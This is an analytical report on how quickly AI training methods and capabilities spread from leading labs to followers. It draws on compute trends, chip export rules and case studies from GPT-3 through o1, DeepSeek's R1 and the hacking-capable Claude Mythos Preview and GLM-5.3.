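The fivefold growth in compute may be a little high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used 4.1-fold for notable models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that compute spending grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is only a rough guide, because it includes the cost of serving customers and a dollar buys more computation each year. With fourfold growth, the two lags in the illustration become 11 months and 2.7 months.

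Individual training runs may be growing more slowly than budgets. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than that.

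The growth of followers' training runs is the best evidence against treating computing power as the main cause of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and fivefold yearly growth from there would reach 10²⁶ in January 2027. If followers can soon train at that scale, more of the leaders' advantage must lie in their methods, their data and the compute they spend on experiments. If training compute stopped growing while methods kept improving, a six-month delay in the spread of methods would leave followers a full six months behind.

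The pace may also have changed in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each predicts unseen text, although Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that competitors can use the figures to see where the company stands. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures don't separate the effect of compute from that of methods. They also leave out reinforcement learning, a limitation of loss in general that Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

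*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, suggests that the acceleration came from OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and applying two years of research at about the same time. Much of the acceleration would then be a one-off. If effective compute really is growing faster than 15-fold a year, both lags are shorter in months than in the illustration.

### What the illustration leaves out

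The formula predicts a longer lag than testers have found. At 15-fold growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fivefold shortage of effective compute, which is less than the tenfold shortage of compute alone. Subtracting the compute part from the measured lag to find secrecy's part would therefore give a negative number. Distillation probably explains some of the discrepancy. The followers' training runs may also be closer in size to the leaders' than their total budgets are. If methods improve tenfold a year, the compute gap alone would produce a seven-month lag.

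DeepSeek's R1 arrived sooner than the formula predicts. Ho guessed that o1 took about ten times as much compute to train as R1, though Ho called this speculative. That should have put DeepSeek ten months behind, but R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. Training models to reason was new and brought large gains quickly, so knowing that it worked probably helped DeepSeek more than extra chips would have.

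The formula also treats compute and methods as separate causes of the gap, but a company with few chips runs fewer experiments, so it finds and reproduces methods more slowly. Part of its lag in methods therefore comes from having less compute, and publication would remove only some of that lag.

Ho thinks that much of what researchers call progress in methods may come from better training data. A laboratory could publish how it filtered its data without releasing the data itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data that a follower would have to buy or make for itself. Publication could therefore pass on only part of the yearly gain.

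The compute gap may not stay at tenfold. If both developers used the same methods, but the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's only threefold, a lag of 10 months would grow to about 15 months after two years.

On some tests the difference would still seem to fade. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any score with an upper limit, such as 100%, two developers' scores eventually converge, even if one developer's effective compute keeps growing faster. On a measure without a limit, such as the longest task a model can complete, the difference can last or grow. The paper also calculates that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors, so it might score 97% where the leader scores 98%. A user who needs routine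 jobs done reliably would hardly notice the difference, but a user who wants to hand over ever longer projects would.

### Methods that pay off mainly at large scale

Researchers express the compute a new training method saves as a compute-equivalent gain. If the method matches the old one's result with a third of the compute, the gain is threefold. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning their gain rises with the compute used in the training run, while the gain from scale-independent methods is the same in every run.

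Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing text, with up to 29 million weights. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of prediction accuracy, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a better level. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a 77-fold gain in efficiency.

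Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the transformer refinements made after 2017 helped about equally at every size. When they extrapolated to 2023, two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule, a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

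Ho pointed out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out data and post-training. But there is other support for the idea that some methods work better at larger scale. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues had already warned that its extrapolations neglected scale-dependence, since older designs can beat the transformer at small sizes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also works better at scale, because a small model rarely succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. Nobody has cleanly measured how the effectiveness of this training depends on scale.

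When a method's gains grow with compute, publishing it helps small developers less. Suppose a new method gives the leader a tenfold gain but a follower with a tenth of the compute only a fivefold gain. Even after publication, the follower has a twentieth of the leader's effective compute. At the growth rates used above, that puts it 13 months behind, instead of the 10 months if the method helped both equally. The effect on a company such as Moonshot is probably modest, since it trains very large models itself. A university laboratory with a thousandth of the leader's compute would lose much more.

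But when a method's benefits depend on scale, the secret can also be harder to discover. A method that looks unremarkable in a small test may be excellent in a large one, and only a company with many chips can run the large test. For a follower, the most valuable part of a paper may be the evidence that the method works at full scale. A laboratory can withhold that evidence even when the idea is public.

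A training method that depends on scale should get harder to keep secret each year as everyone's compute grows, unless followers lose access to chips. Forethought gives the example of a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

### A rare breakthrough kept secret

The best argument for the importance of secrecy is that a few methods matter far more than the average one. Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of small refinements between rare large jumps. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A laboratory that kept such a method secret would have an advantage as large as the tenfold compute gap in the illustration.

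A single large improvement can also set a rival back more than a steady stream of small ones. Suppose the leader finds a method that gives a tenfold improvement, and a rival with equal compute gets it six months later. Without the method, the rival would need 10 months of ordinary growth to reach the leader's new level, so it loses the full six months, compared with 2.4 months in the average case. If the secret held for two years, the rival would lose only 10 months, because ordinary growth would close the gap in that time.

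A follower with a tenth of the compute might lose nothing from the same six-month secret. It would need 10 months to reach the leader's new level even if it had the method from the first day, so learning the method in the sixth month would not delay it. Only a secret lasting more than 10 months would delay it, by up to a further 10 months.

Keeping a breakthrough secret for a short time mainly delays rivals that already have plenty of chips, such as the other American laboratories. To delay a follower with much less computing power, the laboratory would have to keep the secret for most of a year or longer. These results assume that a follower can use a method as soon as it gets it, which is generous, and that the gain is the same at every scale. If the method worked only with more computing power than the follower had, publishing it would not immediately help the follower.

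### Restricting access to chips

The United States has been trying to widen the compute gap directly. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use chips they could not legally import. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a new rule into force to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

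The rule requires exporters to obtain a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, with linked data centres counted as one. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore rules out frontier-scale training on rented chips without a licence, but allows small experiments. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

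Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Yearly releases would therefore put Moonshot three months further behind on average, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before.

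The forecast comes from people with a reason to emphasise the harm. Enforcement is also uncertain. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

A slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to compute alone, because American laboratories have tightened their defences against distillation at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as squeezed by limits on both compute and distillation. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to the defences against distillation and expected the chip rule to push the launch into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company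 says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai has made up for some of the missing compute with a method of its own.

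## How fast did GPT-3 spread after its method was published?

DeepMind trained a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Researchers elsewhere could not get the weights of a roughly equal model until 23 months after publication. Both groups had the paper, so secrecy about the method explains little of the 16-month difference.

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper lists eight sizes of the model, with the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) for each. OpenAI trained each size on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It did not release the weights or its training software. From June 2020, customers could use GPT-3 through an application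 programming interface (API), by sending text to OpenAI's servers and getting the model's reply. Because OpenAI published much of the method, GPT-3 is a baseline for later cases in which developers published much less.

Most of the evidence comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis adds interviews with people at OpenAI and at a group that tried to copy GPT-3.

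### Who caught up, and when

DeepMind's model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and the best results yet on most of the 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). DeepMind finished training it in December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021, so outsiders saw a gap of 19 months between the GPT-3 and Gopher papers. The capability lag between the two finished models was probably about 14 months, because Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. DeepMind needed seven months to finish Gopher once the GPT-3 paper was out, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun building larger language models before it heard of GPT-3.

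Smaller companies took about a year to build models of similar size. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a Korean model with 204 billion weights in May 2021, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs probably finished one with 178 billion that June. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with its PaLM model. Google already had the chips and the engineers, so Cottier attributed the delay to the company paying less attention to large language models.

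In May 2022, Meta became the first developer to deliberately replicate GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, OPT-175B. Researchers could apply for its weights, but the public could not download them. The first similar model that anyone could download was BLOOM, released in the summer of 2022 by the international collaboration BigScience. Cottier was 90% confident that as late as mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had offered a clearly better model than GPT-3 for immediate download.

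Meta took only about 78 days to build OPT-175B, including 33 days of training. Most of the 23 months between GPT-3's paper and OPT-175B's release had passed before the project began. Developers who could afford to copy GPT-3 generally preferred to build something larger or different because it made for a better paper or product. The 23 months therefore mainly reflects how long it took for someone with enough money to want a copy that others could use.

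OPT-175B was also an imperfect copy of GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues called the two models comparable, and OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks when given no worked examples. On average it was about 2% less accurate, which only just met Cottier's standard for a successful copy. People who used both models found OPT-175B noticeably worse. In January 2023 Cottier agreed that it was very likely much less capable overall, and said he would probably no longer count it as a success. So 23 months is best treated as a minimum.

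### Compute first, engineering second

OpenAI had also published the method behind GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in 2019, while initially holding back the largest version's weights. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports that other groups released copies within four to seven months. The two models had similar designs, but GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much compute to train. Because both methods were published, comparing the two models is about as close as the history comes to an experiment on the effect of compute. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 in the meantime and never did so for GPT-3.

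Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. He thought it 90% likely that the true figure was between $15 million and $130 million. Meta spent less on OPT-175B, about $6 million, largely because newer Nvidia chips did more work for the same price. On an average project of this kind, developers spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. This ratio understates the importance of skill, since a company may be unable to hire the right people at any normal salary.

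EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, tried to copy GPT-3 with almost no money. Google lent it chips, but not enough. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up, Shevlane reports, when CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered it free use of its hardware. A global chip shortage then delayed CoreWeave's orders. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The group had based its settings on those published for GPT-3, so a more detailed paper would not have brought it much closer to copying the model.

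The second obstacle was engineering. GPT-2 fitted on a single chip, but GPT-3 had to run across many machines, and using them all efficiently is a specialised skill. Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more. Even Meta's team, with 11 core members, repeatedly had to restart its training run after breakdowns. EleutherAI's main contributor thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips, an estimate Cottier considered too optimistic.

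DeepMind and Google had both chips and engineers. In Cottier's judgement, they had not known that such large models would be so useful, or that the benefits of making them larger were so predictable. The result was therefore the most valuable part of the GPT-3 paper for a rival with plenty of compute.

### Publicity and donated chips

OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. A staff member told Shevlane that releasing "a really big, dull paper" had seemed the responsible thing to do, and OpenAI published it without its usual blog post. Internet searches for GPT-3 stayed low for weeks and peaked in the week of 19–25 July, nearly two months after the paper, once early users of the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software.

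Cottier ranked this publicity as the most important factor speeding the spread of such models, ahead of donated compute and free software. The ranking is hard to check, and he was very unsure whether the excitement had changed any particular lab's plans. If he is right, a company that hides a method but sells the product still reveals much of what a rich competitor wants to know.

Donated compute helped groups that could not have paid for it. CoreWeave provided chips for EleutherAI, and French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer to train BLOOM. The donations brought these groups closer to OpenAI's 2020 level, but the leading developers had advanced further by then.

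### The diffusion cascade

Cottier calls the way free software and other published pieces add up a "diffusion cascade". At first, only one developer has a model, and nobody else knows everything needed to build it. Other developers then publish tools, datasets, smaller models and papers for their own reasons. Each fills a gap, until the full model becomes much easier to copy, even though its owner has released nothing more.

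Meta took most of the settings for its OPT-175B model from the GPT-3 paper. To split the model across chips, it used a technique from Megatron-LM, software that Nvidia had first released in 2019 for training models similar to GPT-2. Part of the training text came from the Pile. EleutherAI had assembled that collection for its own attempt to copy GPT-3, which fell short.

None of these contributors needed OpenAI's permission, and some had strong reasons to publish. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that Megatron-LM runs on. Cottier rated software tools like Megatron-LM as the most important part of the cascade, followed by the details that build up across many papers, and then by smaller models and datasets. He concluded that a developer wanting to slow the spread of a model should protect its training software, data and hardware set-up as well as its weights. But OpenAI did keep its training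 software private, and Nvidia's tools still gave other developers much of the same functionality.

The savings from each published detail look small compared with the 23 months. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved about 8% of the compute needed to copy it, with an interval of 1% to 20%. Without the published settings, a group like EleutherAI would have had to find good ones by trial and error, and it lacked the resources to do that for so large a model.

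### Holding the papers back

Cottier estimated that OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind published Gopher nine months later than it could have. He assumed that testing a finished model and writing the paper takes about three months, and counted the rest of the time between the end of training and publication as delay. Gopher's dates are well documented, but GPT-3's completion date is a guess, so its delay could easily be two or six months.

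The OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. The staff member doubted that the delay achieved much, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count." There was also a risk that another laboratory would publish first. Irving said that DeepMind had withheld Gopher's weights and code to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier guessed that DeepMind had delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason.

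Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much. In GPT-3's case, he based this on how influential the model was once it became public. That reasoning is persuasive because a rival can't respond to a result it hasn't heard of, although he suspected that news sometimes spreads informally between laboratories.

His reason for Gopher was that the paper contained new lessons about training large models. That reason is weaker here because Naver, AI21 Labs, the Chinese company Inspur, and Microsoft working with Nvidia had all announced models with more weights than GPT-3 before the paper appeared. The lessons may still have helped later projects.

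### What if OpenAI had published nothing?

Cottier also estimated how events would have differed if other developers had known less, or more. The table gives his main figures.

| Estimate | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone else would have reached GPT-3's result without the papers behind it | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| Time by which GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
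| Delay to EleutherAI from the lack of published training code | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Delay to EleutherAI from the lack of a ready dataset | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Delay to Meta from the lack of published training code | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |

The six-month figures began with a different question: when would experts in early 2020 have expected a model like GPT-3? The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the paper. The most expensive models had always run ahead of that trend, and allowing for this gave July 2020, only two months after the paper. One researcher guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

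0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He then lowered his estimate from 11 months to six, because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 and a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising. Weighting the inputs equally would have given 13 months before that adjustment. The inputs range from two months to 25, so the estimate depends heavily on one person's judgment of which to trust.

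The first two rows of the table also rely on the same estimate, so their agreement is no extra evidence. The six months in the first row can hardly be counted from the GPT-3 paper's publication in May 2020, because DeepMind took seven months to finish Gopher even with the paper. The figure makes more sense as a delay added to those seven months, which would have moved Gopher's completion from December 2020 to about June 2021.

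On that reading, complete silence about GPT-3 would have produced a secrecy delay of around six months for DeepMind, OpenAI's best-equipped rival. Laboratories today are rarely that silent, since they announce and sell models while hiding how they trained them. If OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 without publishing a paper, DeepMind would still have learned that a much larger model worked, and the delay would probably have been shorter. GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, so a competitor who knew that it worked could guess most of the method. A more intricate method might have delayed rivals for longer.

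Cottier acknowledged that his estimates are uncertain. He consulted about 30 people, of whom roughly 17 had worked on large language models, but the six-month estimate draws on comments from only three. He wrote in one place that using GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI one month, and in another that it saved two weeks. The dates and costs are more reliable than the estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

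The main problem with the sample is that the developers of all nine models published their designs, settings and training processes, so it includes no withheld method to compare with the published ones. A larger sample of similar models would have had the same problem.

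## How fast were results matched when the method was withheld?

Other developers took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and about a year to match GPT-4, although OpenAI withheld the training method both times. Academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in seven and a half months. A Chinese open-weight model came close to matching the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a little over four months. In every case the developer had announced what its system could do, so rivals knew that a working method existed.

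| Result | Announced | Who matched it | Months later | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold (nearly) | 7.5 | Own research from a public outline |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 12 | Own research and a large training run |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | First Chinese model | 14 | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 16 | Own research and a large training run |
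| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1 (open-weight) | 4.3 | Own research, guided by the announcement |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (on some tests) | Less than 1 | Parallel development |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3 (open-weight, in part) | 4.2 | More post-training |

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In the CASP contest, teams predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest, CASP14, by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined the system when the results came out on 30 November, but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021.

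By then a group led from the University of Washington had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and its paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the group had known that AlphaFold 2 used a single trained network to go all the way from the input to the finished shape. They also knew that the network used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, to process a set of related proteins from many species, lined up with one another. They knew that the last part of the network was equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates the predicted shape in the same way. They did not know the detailed design, the formulas that scored the network's errors during training, or DeepMind's training tricks.

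RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90% on the CASP14 proteins, measured by how closely the predicted shape fits the real one. Ho read both scores off a chart and estimated that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. The ten-point gap therefore roughly reflects the combined effect of the unpublished details and AlphaFold 2's extra compute. Ho guessed that the details accounted for some of it.

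The AlphaFold 2 case is the most informative of the four about the effect of withholding methods, because compute was hardly an obstacle. The University of Washington group trained its network on 64 chips for four weeks, and AlphaFold 2 itself needed only about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI withheld the method but planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on whether to publish. In May 2024, OpenAI had still not disclosed even how much data it had used, according to Stanford CRFM's transparency scorecard, *OpenAI* (2024).

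GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI found that a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, after 14 months. That is the longest lag in its comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023, where the average is seven months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 in July 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis led by Ben Cottier. Time reported that lag as about 16 months.

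The Chinese and open-weight dates come from different analyses, so the two-month gap between them may not be meaningful. All three lags start from GPT-4's announcement. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training the model, would add seven months to each.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report contained no new principle that a rival could try. Other companies already knew how to train a transformer and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they lacked experience doing so at GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. A company trying to match GPT-4 had to buy or rent the chips, collect enough data and learn to keep a very large training run going for months.

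Nobody outside these companies knows how much of OpenAI's method they rediscovered. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI but left before it trained GPT-4, so they brought experience with GPT-3 but not the finished method for training GPT-4.

### What was new in o1

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately and does about the same amount of calculation for each word, however hard the question is. A reasoning model first works through the problem at length in writing, where it may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. It writes more for harder problems, and therefore does more calculation on them.

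People could already get a model to reason a little by asking it to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to reason this way. The usual training method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model doesn't need written examples of reasoning to copy. Over many rounds, it picks up habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result before relying on it.

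When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning and charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. It withheld the algorithm, the practice problems, the scoring rules, the model's size and the amount of compute used.

OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, while its earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12%. According to Epoch AI, o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 29 points on difficult mathematics problems.

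### DeepSeek's R1 and the other followers

DeepSeek put a preview of a reasoning model on its website on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November, and Google followed with an experimental version of Gemini in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek started with V3, its own large pretrained model. In a first experiment, it gave V3 mathematics and programming problems and rewarded only correct answers and the right layout. For each problem, the algorithm sampled a group of attempts and reinforced those that scored above the group's average, which avoids training a second network to judge the attempts. The model had no examples of good reasoning to imitate, but the share of AIME problems it solved on the first try rose from 16% to 71%.

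The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained V3 on a few thousand readable solutions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It then collected about 800,000 good examples, most of them written by the model from that stage, retrained V3 on them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems.

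Later that month, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that the paper showed DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. This is unusually good evidence of rediscovery, because Chen knew both methods and a company has little to gain from crediting a rival with its ideas. But "independently" can only mean that DeepSeek worked out the details itself, because OpenAI had already made public which kind of training to use. DeepSeek may also have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI did not sell o1's raw reasoning.

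*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but R1 did not fully catch up with o1 on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks. OpenAI had shown a stronger successor, o3, a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025. In Epoch AI's scores, no Chinese model had passed o3 by December 2025. A recipe for reasoning models had been public for almost a year by then, and many Chinese developers had used the same general approach, so a missing method is not a good explanation for that longer lag.

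### What the compute estimates measure

Ho guessed that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, assuming that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. The guess is therefore an estimate for GPT-4o, and the tenfold difference is mostly between two pretrained models. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was ten times as efficient as OpenAI's.

The difference in training compute between R1 and V3, the model it started from, is a better guide to how much compute the new method needed. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and R1 took 4 × 10²⁴, including those for V3. Turning V3 into R1 therefore took about 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 15% of R1's total. This leaves out failed experiments, which may have used much more.

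The dates also suggest that secrecy did not delay the finished R1 for long. DeepSeek announced V3 in late December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later. If OpenAI had published its full method in September, DeepSeek would still have had to finish V3 before training R1 from it, so secrecy might have delayed R1 by a few weeks. The delay could be longer if V3 was ready well before its announcement, and DeepSeek could certainly have begun its small experiments sooner if OpenAI had published a paper.

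Anthropic may have been much faster than DeepSeek. Ho had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, and thought this plausible. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic spent nearly all of those five months on things other than finding the method, and release dates can greatly overstate how long a method takes to reproduce.

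### Why rivals matched o1 faster than GPT-4

The method behind o1 was cheap to add to an existing model. To match o1, a rival could train its best model further, for something like the 15% that DeepSeek spent, whereas matching GPT-4 had required pretraining a model on a scale that few had attempted. By September 2024 several companies had a model about as good as GPT-4 to start from. Practice problems were also easy to find, since mathematics questions with known answers and programs with tests are plentiful.

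The announcement also helped other developers. Ho compares such cases to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. A laboratory has many more ideas than it can test at scale. Once it knows that a rival's idea works, it can move its researchers and chips to that idea with much less risk of wasting them. OpenAI's charts also showed that more training of this kind kept improving the results.

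Announcing a result can narrow the search for other developers, but it does not give them the full method. DeepSeek's paper describes two failed approaches, both of which outsiders had suggested as explanations of o1. In one, a second model scored each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. In the other, the model searched through a branching tree of partial solutions, as chess programs do. Similarly, the University of Washington group knew the main parts of AlphaFold 2's design but had to work out how to build and train them.

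GPT-4's announcement was less useful to rivals. It showed that a bigger, better-trained transformer could pass a bar exam, which encouraged investment, but rivals still had to do most of the work of building one.

Part of the difference between the two cases comes from stronger competition. Far more companies were training large models in 2024 than in 2023, and they had more money and chips. The Decoder reported that since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. o1 led for just over three months, longer than any other model except GPT-4. With only two cases, we can't tell how much the cheap method, the announcement and the stronger competition each contributed to the faster catch-up.

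If the story about Anthropic is right, laboratories that rely on secrecy may gain little time by withholding a method once they have announced the result. OpenAI may have delayed a well-equipped competitor by only two weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

OpenAI had withheld only the method behind o1, but in April 2026 Anthropic withheld both the method and the model for Claude Mythos Preview. It announced that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level and wanted defenders to have a head start, so it gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues reported that these partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

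OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute described the two models' improvements as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested a frontier model in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so it was almost certainly heading for the same result already, and neither a leak nor the announcement is needed to explain the match.

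Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, 129 days after Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company held back the weights for another two weeks for safety work. Anthropic gives the gap as five months, counting to late September, when it published its tests of GLM-5.3.

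Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview. Z.ai's model card calls that model Claude Fable 5, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the same scores for Mythos 5. The table uses the model card's name. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can find known flaws. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

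| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours (of 869) | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai had caught up with the best American models only on CyberGym, a test that no longer separates strong models well. GLM-5.2 scored within seven points of Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym but completed less than a sixth as many ExploitGym tasks. GLM-5.3 was still far behind on the two harder tests, although it had more than doubled its predecessor's results in about two months.

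The gap with Mythos Preview itself was smaller. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3 came near it in Anthropic's tests of building attacks. Outside benchmarks, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

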